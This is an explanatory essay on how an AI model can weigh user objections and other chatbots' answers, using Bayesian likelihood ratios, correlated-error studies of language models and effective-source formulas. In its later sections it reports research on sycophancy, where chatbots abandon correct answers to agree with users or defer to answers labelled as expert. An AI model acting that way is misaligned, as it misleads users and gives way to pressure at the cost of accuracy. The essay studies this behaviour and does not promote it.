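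It is reasonable to think that false claims come from misinformation more often than true ones do, but it is a mistake to assume a claim is false while measuring the evidence for it. Suppose the assistant gives a 20% chance that a ferry takes bicycles, and a user objects that it does. Half of the users who might write in have been aboard and are right 95% of the time. The other half would repeat a post saying the ferry takes bicycles, whether or not it was true, and the assistant has already counted that post. A user would then object 97.5% of the time if the ferry takes bicycles and 52.5% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.9, so the assistant should raise its estimate to 32%.

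An assistant that reasons in a circle first assumes that the ferry doesn't take bicycles. If so, about 95% of objectors are repeating the post, so the assistant treats the objection as nearly worthless and moves its estimate only to 21%. It would discount the next passenger's objection in the same way.

Steadfast philosophers reply that strong evidence about the question itself may sometimes count against the objector. Christensen discusses a version of the restaurant case that seems to support them. One diner works out the shares on paper, checks them several times with a calculator, and gets $43 every time. A friend who appears to have been just as careful gets $45. Many people think the diner should barely lower their confidence in $43. Ernest Sosa and Jennifer Lackey take such cases to show that the diner's own calculation can justify trusting the friend's answer less.

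Christensen accepts the verdict, but for a different reason. Two people who had both checked so carefully would almost never disagree, so something strange has happened. One of them may be drunk, joking or lying, and the diner can rule out more of these possibilities for himself than for his friend. The diner could have written this argument down before the bill arrived, since it doesn't use the $43 figure.

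An assistant that has just read the ferry company's current conditions could use either argument against a user who contradicts them, but an assistant that relies on its training data for a recent event can use neither. The training data of the ChatGPT version that *Wired* tested ended in September 2024 and contained no evidence about what happened in January 2026, so even a steadfast philosopher would have no grounds for defending its denial.

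Christensen also allows a person to doubt a stranger who disagrees with them about two dozen unrelated claims, because one of the two must be badly unreliable and each may have better reason to trust himself than the other. This reasoning is risky for an assistant because a model with old data and no search tool could disagree with a well-informed user about two dozen recent events and be the unreliable one.

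### When the dependent group is the majority

The same circular reasoning can occur in a program that has no opinion to defend. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) had 13 AI agents answer the same multiple-choice questions. The agents ran on only five models, and agents that share a model tend to share its mistakes. Berti-Equille's method estimates how reliable each agent is and gives each group of dependent agents roughly one vote in total. It can find these groups from a record of which model each agent runs on, from how often agents give the same answer, or from how often they share answers that the method currently estimates to be wrong.

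One test added artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each question. The method was only about 46% accurate when it looked for shared errors. It had taken the artificial agents' answer as its best estimate of the truth, so they seemed to share no errors and kept their votes. It was about 86% accurate when it used the record of underlying models. When Berti-Equille hid the artificial agents' common origin, the method still reached about 72% by using simple agreement, which doesn't require estimating the truth.

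An assistant should judge where an objection came from using evidence that doesn't depend on its own answer, such as a named source or the user's reply to a question. If its training data contains a thousand copies of one mistaken page, the mistake will look true to the assistant, so a user who has seen otherwise will seem misled.

Discounting a group because its members agree can also lower accuracy when the group is right. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the discount raised accuracy to about 72%, from 62% with a simple majority vote, but the largest group in that pool of agents was also the least accurate. Berti-Equille then tried hundreds of smaller pools of the same agents. Among the random pools, the discount beat the majority vote in 98% of those where the largest group was not the most accurate, but lost in 84% of those where it was.

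Berti-Equille tried two statistics, but neither could distinguish these situations without an answer key. Over all the questions together, they did barely better than a coin toss. Twenty questions with known answers were enough to pick out a single agent that scored about 80%, against 71% for the discounted vote. An assistant will probably learn more by checking one or two of the user's claims than by trying to infer who copied whom.

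### The cost of presuming an echo

An assistant that assumes every objecting user is repeating another source will sometimes dismiss the only person in the conversation who has seen the ferry. This is unfair to that user, whom the assistant discounts because of what other users do. It also wastes the passenger's observation, which may not exist anywhere else, whereas an assistant that wrongly ignores a user repeating a web page can often still find the page.

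Training a model to resist users can make it suspicious of objections in general, including correct ones. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), researchers took 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly and simulated a user who offered the right answer but admitted to being unsure. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. Models trained with another method resisted false claims well and still accepted 65% to 80%, so a model can resist users without being as suspicious as the first group. These were small, older models, and the test didn't vary where the corrections came from.

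When the origin of an objection stays unknown, Christensen's account suggests giving it some weight, but less than an objection from a known passenger. He rejects a rule that we must move towards the view of anyone we have no independent reason to think less reliable than ourselves, because it would mean giving way to people we know nothing about. He prefers a rule under which we should move further the stronger our reasons are for thinking that the other person is well placed to know.

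The more common echoes are, the less an objection of unknown origin should move the assistant. With the figures used above, an objection from someone who had certainly been aboard would raise the assistant's estimate from 20% to 83%. If nine in ten objectors had been aboard, the estimate should rise to 62%, and if only one in ten had, to 22%. The assistant should judge the share of objectors with firsthand experience from the subject and the kind of message, not from how wrong the objection seems. Many people who write about a local ferry will have used it, but almost nobody who disputes the distance to a star has measured it. If the user doesn't answer when asked where the objection came from, the assistant can still give its revised estimate, mention how old its information is, and suggest calling the ferry company.

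## Working out how much weight is left

Once the assistant has some idea of where an objection came from, it can estimate how much the objection adds. As in the ferry example, it multiplies its odds on the user's claim by the objection's likelihood ratio. The hard part is finding that ratio, which depends on how the user's opinion is connected to the evidence the assistant has already counted.

### Counted or new

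By Elga's condition, a second-hand objection loses its weight only if the assistant has already counted the root.

Suppose a user describes a painful wrist after a fall. The assistant replies that it is probably sprained and gives a 20% chance that it is broken. The user objects that a doctor who looked at the X-ray wrote in a letter that it is broken. The user has observed nothing new, but the letter is new evidence for the assistant. If such letters are right 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. The odds of a break rise from 1:4 to 19:4, so the assistant should now be 83% confident that the wrist is broken.

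The user's brother, who has read the same letter, then joins the conversation and agrees with her. His agreement has a ratio of 1, so the assistant should stay at 83%. If it treated him as a second doctor, it would multiply by 19 again and wrongly reach 99%.

This assumes that the user reports the letter correctly. If she has a 5% chance of misreading it, she will say the wrist is broken 90.5% of the time when it is (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05) and 9.5% of the time when it isn't. The ratio falls to about 9.5, and the assistant's estimate reaches only 70%. Her brother's agreement now adds some evidence, because two people are unlikely to misread the same letter independently, and it raises the estimate to 82%. But however many relatives read the letter, the estimate can't pass 83%, because they can establish only what the doctor wrote, which a photograph of the letter would also show.

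An assistant can also have a document and still give it too little weight. If the user had pasted the letter at the start and the assistant had given it a ratio of 4 instead of 19, an objection that referred back to the letter would be a good reason to correct the mistake. The assistant's estimate should then rise, even though the objection adds no new evidence about the wrist.

### Evidence that partly overlaps

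A user and an assistant will often share some but not all of their evidence. In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) propose that people in this position should combine their evidence instead of their opinions, counting shared evidence only once.

In their example, Ahmed and Beatrice are deciding whether to hire a television developer by estimating the chance that the developer's next show will succeed. Each starts from complete ignorance, which the method treats as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Ahmed knows of six successful shows and two failures, so his estimate is 7 out of 10. Beatrice knows of two successes and six failures, so hers is 3 out of 10. Their estimates average 50%. When they compare lists, they find two failures on both. Together they know of eight successes and six failures, so with the imaginary pair the estimate becomes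 9 out of 16, or 56%. The average was too low because it counted the shared failures twice.

Ahmed and Beatrice couldn't have made this correction if they had known only each other's percentages. Babic and colleagues show how to find the range of reasonable answers in that situation. If two people have equal amounts of evidence and estimate 70% and 30%, their combined estimate could be anywhere from 41% to 59%, depending on what evidence they share. An assistant combining its view with a user's should therefore ask what the user has read or seen, which is more useful than asking how sure the user is.

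Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, calculates how confident a listener should be when two people agree but share some of their evidence. An urn holds 25 white and 25 black marbles, and one of the 50 carries an invisible mark. Ivy sees a jar containing the marked marble and nine others. Seven of the ten are white, so she is 70% confident that the marked one is white. Zack then looks at a jar that also contains the marked marble and nine others, and he too is 70% confident. If his other nine marbles are the same as Ivy's, the listener should be 70% confident. If they are a fresh draw, the listener should multiply the odds (7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9), which gives 84%. The listener's confidence should rise almost linearly as the overlap shrinks, so if about half the evidence is shared, it should be about 77%.

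Weatherson also considers a case where one of two experts has seen more marbles, but the listener doesn't know which. The best approximate policy is to follow whoever is clearly further from 50%, because strong opinions usually come from more evidence. If one says 40% and the other 80%, the listener should be 80% confident. An assistant shouldn't apply this policy to users, because it assumes that both people are exactly as confident as their evidence warrants, and a user who has read a single viral post may be very sure of its claim.

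### When the user may have copied

The calculation from an earlier example, which mixed ferry passengers with people repeating a post, works for any chance of copying. Suppose the assistant is 90% confident that a ferry doesn't take bicycles, after taking into account a post in which someone claimed that it does. A user then objects that it does. Let c be the chance that the user is just repeating the post. Otherwise the user has judged the matter separately, and such users are right 80% of the time.

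Everyone who copies the post will object either way, along with 80% of the rest if the ferry takes bicycles and 20% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore

[c + 0.8(1 − c)] ÷ [c + 0.2(1 − c)].

The assistant's odds on its own answer start at 9 to 1, and it divides them by this ratio.

| Chance of copying (c) | Chance of objecting if the ferry takes bicycles | Chance of objecting if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Assistant's remaining confidence |
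|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 89% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |

Even a moderate chance of copying removes most of the weight. At c = 0.29 the ratio falls to 2, so two such objections, made separately, equal one from a user who certainly didn't copy. The ratio falls because copying makes mistaken objections much more common. When c goes from 0 to 0.5, the chance of a correct objection rises only from 80% to 90%, but the chance of a mistaken one triples.

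Expertise can't make up for this, because the ratio could not exceed 1 ÷ c even if users who judged for themselves were never wrong. At c = 0.5 that limit is 2, which would leave the assistant 82% confident in its own answer. Finding out whether the user copied therefore helps more than finding out how much the user knows about ferries.

The formula assumes that people are as likely to copy the post when it is false as when it is true. If they are more likely to copy it when it is true, as Coady thinks many people are, the objection deserves more weight. If users copy a true post 60% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, the ratio is about 1.8 instead of 1.5. The formula also assumes that the assistant has already counted the post properly. If the post is new to it, a user who copies it is in the same position as the user with the doctor's letter.

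### Several people with the same objection

A user may add that four friends agree. If the five opinions are partly dependent, they count for more than one independent opinion but less than five. A standard formula gives the equivalent number.

It is easiest to derive for estimates of a quantity. Suppose k people each estimate how long the crossing takes. Let v be the variance of one person's error, which is the average of its square if the errors are as often too high as too low. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. To find the variance of the group's average, add up the k individual variances, add r × v for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of people, and divide by k². The result is

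v × [1 + (k − 1)r] ÷ k.

The average of n independent estimates has a variance of v ÷ n. The two are equal when

n = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r].

This n is the effective number of sources. Five sources are worth about 2.8 independent ones at r = 0.2, and about 1.2 at r = 0.77. If each person is typically wrong by 10 minutes, the average of five independent estimates is typically wrong by 4.5 minutes. That error rises to 6 minutes at r = 0.2 and to 9 minutes at r = 0.77, which is hardly better than asking one person.

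Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem, focusing on normally distributed (bell-curve) errors, and found that each extra dependent source can quickly become almost worthless. Under the formula, any number of sources is worth at most 1 ÷ r independent ones, which is five at r = 0.2 and 1.3 at r = 0.77. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for yes-or-no votes, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used it to estimate that nine AI models were worth about 2.2 independent judges.

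The formula treats every pair of sources as equally correlated, and can mislead when they aren't. Suppose four friends all copied one post and the fifth took the ferry. Six of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and the other four have a correlation of 0, so the average is 0.6 and the formula gives about 1.5 sources. There are two independent sources, the post and the passenger. The formula gives fewer because it describes a plain average, in which the post gets four times the passenger's weight. An assistant that can see the groups should count each group once.

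Like conditional independence, the correlation r must be measured with the true answer held fixed. If two independent sources are each right 80% of the time and half of the questions have the answer yes, their answers have a correlation of 0.36 across all the questions, even though their errors are unrelated. Putting 0.36 into the formula would give five independent sources the weight of about two. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a model's repeated judgements of the same item seemed much more correlated for two reasoning models than for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers analysed the correct and incorrect items separately.

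Applying the effective number to a unanimous yes-or-no objection gives only a rough answer. Suppose all five people say that the ferry takes bicycles, each is right 80% of the time, and r = 0.2. Treating them as 2.8 separate objections with a ratio of 4 gives a combined ratio of about 47. The true figure depends on how the correlation arises:

- If each person separately has a 45% chance of repeating the same post, which is also right 80% of the time and which the assistant hasn't counted, the ratio is about 42. An assistant that was 90% confident that the ferry doesn't take bicycles should become 82% confident that it does.
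- If there is a 20% chance that all five are repeating that post, and otherwise all five judged separately, the ratio is only about 10, and the assistant should be about 54% confident that the ferry takes bicycles.

Both arrangements have a correlation of 0.2 between any two people. The second produces many more unanimous mistakes, because when the post is wrong it can mislead everybody at once.

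### A critic who resembles the assistant

When objectors are correlated, they count as fewer independent objectors. Correlation between the assistant and a single objector has a different effect, because they have disagreed.

On a yes-or-no question, exactly one side of a disagreement is right. Let a be the assistant's accuracy, b the critic's accuracy, and s the share of questions that both get right. The assistant alone is right on a − s of the questions, and the critic alone is right on b − s. When they disagree, the chance that the assistant is right is therefore

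(a − s) ÷ (a + b − 2s).

If a and b are equal, this is 50% whatever the value of s. Suppose both are right 90% of the time. They disagree on 18% of questions if their errors are independent, and on fewer than 4% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. In both cases, each is right in half of the disagreements.

When the assistant and the critic differ in accuracy, correlation between them increases the more accurate one's advantage. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time and the critic 85%.

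| | Independent errors | Correlation of about 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80.75% | 84% |
| Only the assistant right | 14.25% | 11% |
| Only the critic right | 4.25% | 1% |
| Both wrong | 0.75% | 4% |
| Assistant's share of the disagreements | 77% | 92% |

The correlation in the last column is (s − ab) ÷ √[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)], or (0.84 − 0.8075) ÷ 0.078. The assistant is ten percentage points more accurate than the critic, so the share of questions that only the assistant gets right is always ten points larger than the share that only the critic gets right. Correlation lowers both shares by 3.25 points, which removes most of the critic's share.

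If the assistant starts out 95% confident, its confidence should fall to 77% when an independent critic disagrees, but only to 92% when this correlated one does. At a correlation of about 0.47, it shouldn't fall at all. The highest correlation possible with these accuracies is about 0.55, at which the critic is never right alone.

An assistant that knows only that a critic learned from the same sources can conclude that they will seldom disagree, but it can't tell who will be right when they do. Shared sources alone are therefore not a reason to dismiss the critic. The 92% depends on the assistant being the more accurate of the two. If the critic is right 95% of the time and the assistant 85%, the same correlation makes the critic right in 92% of their disagreements.

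A shared origin can't fully explain the critic's objection either, because a critic who used only what the two share, and in the same way, would have agreed with the assistant. The critic must have seen something else or reasoned differently, or one of them made a mistake, and it could equally have been the assistant. Paula's case is different because the assistant knows exactly why she disagrees, having already weighed the chatbot's answer she pasted.

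These figures use each side's general accuracy. If the assistant knows that one side is much better on timetables, it should use their accuracies on timetables instead. On questions with many possible answers, the two sides can disagree and both be wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent and they never make the same mistake, then each is right in 44% of their disagreements and neither is right in 11%.

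### Objections the assistant could have expected

Mulligan argues in *The Epistemology of Disagreement* that philosophers should stop looking for one rule that covers every disagreement, and that people should instead treat each opinion they hear as data and work out its likelihood ratio given the opinions they have already heard.

With several people, this soon requires more probabilities than anyone can supply, so Mulligan recommends a shortcut from the statisticians Christian Genest and Mark Schervish:

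new confidence = old confidence + λ × (reported confidence − expected confidence).

The weight λ (lambda) represents how much independent insight the other person offers. The part in brackets is the difference between what that person said and what one expected them to say. When several people give opinions, one adds a term for each person.

Mulligan applies this to three equally successful gamblers who are all 80% confident that a horse called Judy's Lightning will win. Two of them judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, and the third uses a mathematical system. The first gambler expected the colleague who shares her method to say 80%, so his agreement changes nothing. She expected only 40% from the mathematician and gives him a weight of 0.3, so his opinion raises her confidence by 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.12, to 92%.

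Kenny Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the odds, which would instead take her from 80% to 94% after hearing from either colleague alone. They suggest correcting for dependence by raising each person's odds to a power. Two perfectly correlated people would each get a power of one half, and so count together as one. They also use powers to represent expertise, and Mulligan objects that this can give absurd results. If someone who is 40% confident hears 70% from an expert whose opinion has a power of 2, the answer is 78%, which is higher than either opinion. This is a good objection to powers above 1, but it doesn't affect the smaller powers used for correlated sources, which work like the effective number of sources.

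Mulligan's weights can reproduce both main views about disagreement. In the restaurant case, giving the friend a weight of 0.5 produces the equal weight view. If a colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4, the weight is close to 0 and the result is steadfast. A forecaster should also give a weight of 0 to another forecaster who uses only data the first already has, even if the other is better at forecasting. Mulligan adds in a footnote that the second opinion deserves some weight if either forecaster could misread the data, or if turning data into a forecast takes judgement. Both conditions are common, so a user who has read the same page as the assistant may still be worth hearing on what it means.

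The shortcut gives the same results as the copying formula. In the earlier example, the assistant gave a 10% chance that the ferry takes bicycles. If half of users copy the post, it should expect an objection 63% of the time, and the weight is about 0.12. Counting an objection as a report of 100%, the new estimate is 0.10 + 0.12 × (1 − 0.63), or about 14%, which leaves the assistant 86% confident in its own answer, as before. If nobody copies, it should expect an objection only 26% of the time, and the weight is 0.28. Copying therefore makes the objection less surprising and less informative. The shortcut is limited because the weight could be calculated here only from likelihoods that were already known, whereas Mulligan's 0.3 for the mathematician is a judgement.

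Vavova (2014) also argues, in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, that disagreement should carry more weight when people had good reason not to expect it. Two careful friends rarely disagree about a bill, so when they do, each has a strong reason to suspect a mistake. On a hard moral question, they should already be unsure because they know how easily people go wrong, so they learn less from disagreeing.

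The copying formula supports this when a user contradicts the source they usually copy. Suppose a user repeats a touring club's page nine times out of ten, and the assistant has already counted the page. If the page states that the ferry takes bicycles, the user's objection that it does has a ratio of only 1.07. If the page states that the ferry doesn't take bicycles, the user can't have copied the same objection from it, so the objection must come from the user's own judgement. The ratio is then 0.8(1 − c) ÷ 0.2(1 − c), which is 4 whatever the value of c. People who usually follow a source therefore keep their full weight when they contradict it, provided they have a reason. Barnett's Chad would still add nothing, because he contradicts Beth only when his die lands on six.

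However surprising an objection is, it has weight only if a user is more likely to make it when the assistant is wrong than when the assistant is right. People rarely deny that 2 + 2 = 4, but a colleague who does is probably joking or has made a slip, whatever the truth about arithmetic. Suppose instead that the assistant has read a ferry company's notice and is 90% confident that the ferry doesn't take bicycles. A user who works for the company objects that the notice is out of date and bicycles are now allowed. If employees would write this 10% of the time when it is true and 0.5% of the time when it is false, the objection is unlikely either way, but it is 20 times as likely when it is true. The assistant's confidence in its answer should therefore fall to 31%.

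## When the objection comes from another chatbot

Many people who use chatbots use more than one. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a February 2026 survey. Pew's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) uses the same survey and gives the shares for seven chatbots, from 44% for ChatGPT to 3% for Character.ai. These shares add up to 116%, and about half of adults use chatbots, so the average user uses at least two.

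Some users check one chatbot against another. In a marketing firm's April 2026 survey of 2,127 US adults, published in National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, 15% of those who use AI said they verify answers by asking a different AI tool, and 41% by asking the same tool again. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, read 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal advice. Most didn't mention any checking, but 15 described asking several chatbots the same question. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, found Reddit users who tested ChatGPT for flattery by giving Claude or Gemini the same prompts. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), a designer found decisions easier when GPT and Bard emphasised the same problem.

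Agreement between chatbots is only reassuring if they tend to make different mistakes.

### How often chatbots share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice exam questions, using 71 models from one public leaderboard, Helm, and 349 from another, run by HuggingFace. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the two models chose the same one 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On HuggingFace, where most questions have nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

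Models shared more wrong answers when they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. On Helm, having the same maker was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, while a one-standard-deviation rise in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5. Someone who moves from one leading chatbot to another may therefore gain less independence than the different names suggest. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

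The comparison with random choice makes the models look more alike than they are, because some wrong options would tempt anybody. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs of their 38 models still shared more mistakes than those estimates predicted.

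They also tried to predict which pairs of models would share wrong answers. They collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then used a compression program to measure how far two models' texts shared patterns of wording. Across ten tests, the pairs with the least similar patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Differences in meaning predicted almost none of this agreement, so two chatbots whose replies make different points may still share their mistakes. The link with wording was modest, and an assistant can't measure it from one pasted paragraph.

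A majority vote among models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and no web access. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. The models averaged about 75%, and if their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

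Giving weak models an equal vote also does harm. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested every group of three from 15 models and found that the majority vote usually did worse than the best member, by 10 points on average on a hard set of questions.

The highest correlation comes from a forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range from a separate 2014 study.

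That contrast is less striking than it looks, because the measure combines events that happened with events that didn't. Any two cautious forecasters will be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters average 70% on those and 30% on the rest. Even if their individual forecasts vary independently around those averages by about 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.7. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

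Other studies find lower correlations, but these still reduce how much each extra answer adds. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, measured a correlation of 0.285 among seven models. By the formula for the effective number of sources, those seven are worth 2.58 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities and found an error correlation of 0.59 between different models. At that level, even 30 estimates are worth only 1.65 independent ones. The correlation between two answers from the same model was 0.91, so the 41% of users who check an answer by asking the same tool again may learn very little.

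Having the same maker is a weak predictor of whether chatbots fail on the same questions. Chen found correlations of 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* could not distinguish related models from unrelated ones. In the Colombian study, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also made by Anthropic.

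Most of these tests used multiple choice, which can mislead in either direction. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that part of the pattern in 24 models' errors came from a preference for certain answer letters, mostly in one small model. Answer options also let some models guess correctly. When Chen gave a large pool of models 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model got each question right with options, but every model got the same 10 wrong without them. Users mostly ask questions without options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often all the chatbots a user might consult are wrong, though the chatbots may give different wrong answers. If they are all wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same wrong answer, as four models did on 172 of 3,000 items about the world's writing systems in *The Digital Afterlife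 of Empires* (2026).

Newer models have long since replaced Spiro's three and most of those that Kim and Nee tested. Chen included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were new in June 2026, and found that the newest models still failed together with the rest. If the trend that Kim and colleagues found has continued, today's chatbots make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

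### Three chatbots against one

Suppose the assistant gives a 20% chance that a ferry takes bicycles, and a user reports that three other chatbots all say it does. If each chatbot is four times as likely to say this when it's true as when it's false, and their answers are independent, the assistant should move to 94%. At the correlation of 0.285 that Nee and colleagues measured, the three chatbots count as about 1.9 independent ones, which gives 78%. At a correlation of 0.59, they count as about 1.4, which gives 63%. One chatbot alone would give 50%, so at the higher correlation the other two together add only 13 points.

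These figures are rough, partly because they leave out the assistant's own overlap with the other three chatbots. Counting the chatbots on each side also doesn't explain why they disagree. The assistant may have made a mistake, the other three may have seen a newer page, or the user may have asked all three the same leading question.

A single chatbot that disagrees with the others may also have caught an error, but its disagreement alone is weak evidence. In the Colombian results, all 15 models were right on 31% of the questions. The majority was right on another 53%, with at least one model disagreeing, and wrong on 14% where at least one model had the right answer. So on questions where some models were right and others wrong, the majority was right roughly 79% of the time.

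Which model disagrees matters a good deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6 points higher than the majority vote, so when only one of the two was right, it was more often Gemini. Nee and colleagues found something similar when they weighted each model's vote by its record on other questions. The weighted vote was right 96.2% of the time, compared with 88.6% for a simple count and 95.3% for the best model alone.

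*Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026) recommends finding out why models' answers differ before choosing between them. The models may have interpreted the task differently. For instance, one may have taken "bicycles" to include folding bikes in a bag. A clearer question resolves that kind of disagreement. If the answers really contradict each other on a fact, the paper prioritizes checking an original source over asking more models.

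### When the other chatbot has something new

A chatbot that has looked something up is a different kind of source from one relying only on its training. Manrique and colleagues withheld web access to measure what the models had learned in training. Two of the ten questions the models found hardest concerned a 2014 resolution that the prompt didn't include, and another concerned a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling too recent for their training data. A chatbot given the resolution could have answered the first two correctly while contradicting nearly all the others.

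The assistant should therefore give another chatbot's answer as much weight as the evidence behind it when the assistant lacks that evidence, as with the doctor's letter. Examples include today's timetable or a booking confirmation that the user uploaded only to the other chatbot.

A citation doesn't prove that a chatbot looked anything up. In the Colombian study, only about half of the legal provisions that models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong provision or didn't exist, so the assistant should open the link. Even a chatbot that searches may pass on only part of what is available. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reports that, of 27 systems analyzed, even the most varied gave a range of claims nearly 19% narrower than an ordinary web search. So a user who pastes search results is more likely to bring something new than one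 who pastes a chatbot's summary.

A newer model's training data may cover recent changes, even if the model didn't search for them. If the ferry company changed its rules in April and the assistant's training data ends in March, only a chatbot with later data could have learned the new rules in training. The assistant should find out which version the user consulted, since people often know only the brand.

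When a stronger model disagrees with the assistant, its objection deserves weight, and the overlap in their training makes the stronger model even more likely to be right. This applies only if the model is stronger on the subject in question. An objection from a model that is far better at mathematics should make the assistant recheck a proof, but that model has no special knowledge of ferries.

Models don't seem to judge another chatbot's answer purely on its merits. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models answers labelled as coming from either human experts or other language models. The models revised their own answers more readily to match those labelled as experts', even when those were wrong. An assistant with the same habit could give too little weight to a chatbot that has just read a timetable, and too much to a chatbot's answer that the user passes off as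 an expert's.

### When the user told the chatbot what to think

Suppose a user believes that a ferry takes bicycles and asks another chatbot, "They let you take bikes on that ferry, right?" The chatbot agrees, and the user pastes its reply as a second opinion. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the ferry takes bicycles, an assistant that treats the reply as independent evidence counts the user's belief twice.

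Nee and colleagues recorded how often each model was right at first, how often it switched from a right answer to a wrong one suggested by a user, and how often it switched from a wrong answer to a right one suggested by a user. With some simplification, these three rates give the likelihood ratio of a chatbot's agreement.

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was right 92.9% of the time. If the user's claim is true, the model agrees whenever it was right to begin with, plus 82.2% of the times when it wasn't, for a total of 98.7%. If the claim is false, it agrees in the 7.1% of cases where it would have made the mistake anyway, plus 19.4% of the rest, for a total of 25.1%. The model is therefore about 3.9 times as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one (98.7 ÷ 25.1). If the user had asked a neutral question, the ratio would have been about 13 (92.9 ÷ 7.1).

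| Model | Right at first | Gives up a right answer for the user's wrong one | Accepts the user's right answer after a mistake | Ratio if asked neutrally | Ratio if the user suggested the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3% | 4.7% | 59.0% | 20 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 8.3% | 79.9% | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.9% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 13 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9% | 47.6% | 99.8% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
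| SmolLM3-3B | 68.5% | 100% | 100% | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The ratios are approximate because the rates come from questions with four options, while the calculation treats the question as yes-or-no and assumes that a model that already agrees with the user keeps its answer. Still, they show that accuracy alone doesn't make a chatbot's agreement good evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 was right more often than GPT-4o, but its agreement was slightly weaker evidence once the user had suggested the answer. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, followed every suggestion, so its agreement provided no evidence.

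All of these are older models, but newer ones can still give way, especially on questions they can't answer. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned a correct answer under pressure in only 1 of 80 cases where it could solve the problem. Where it couldn't, it adopted the user's answer in 13 of 24. With reasoning set to maximum, neither of the two models tested adopted the answer the user was pushing in nearly 1,200 conversations. But those were puzzles that a model can solve by thinking for longer. A chatbot can't work out whether a ferry takes bicycles that way, so without a search tool it is in roughly the same position as Claude Sonnet 5 on the problems it couldn't solve.

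*I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a test by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disputed 15 models' correct answers about climate change. All 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth then held 27 similar conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and one of the three gave way.

Users can also lead a chatbot by pasting in the assistant's answer and asking what is wrong with it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) had models review other models' work for errors. Of the 2,759 errors they reported, 771 were real, or about 28%. Among those that reviewers labelled critical, about 37% were real. An assistant that receives such a list should check each point, since a few may be real and important, but the length of the list is not evidence that its answer was bad.

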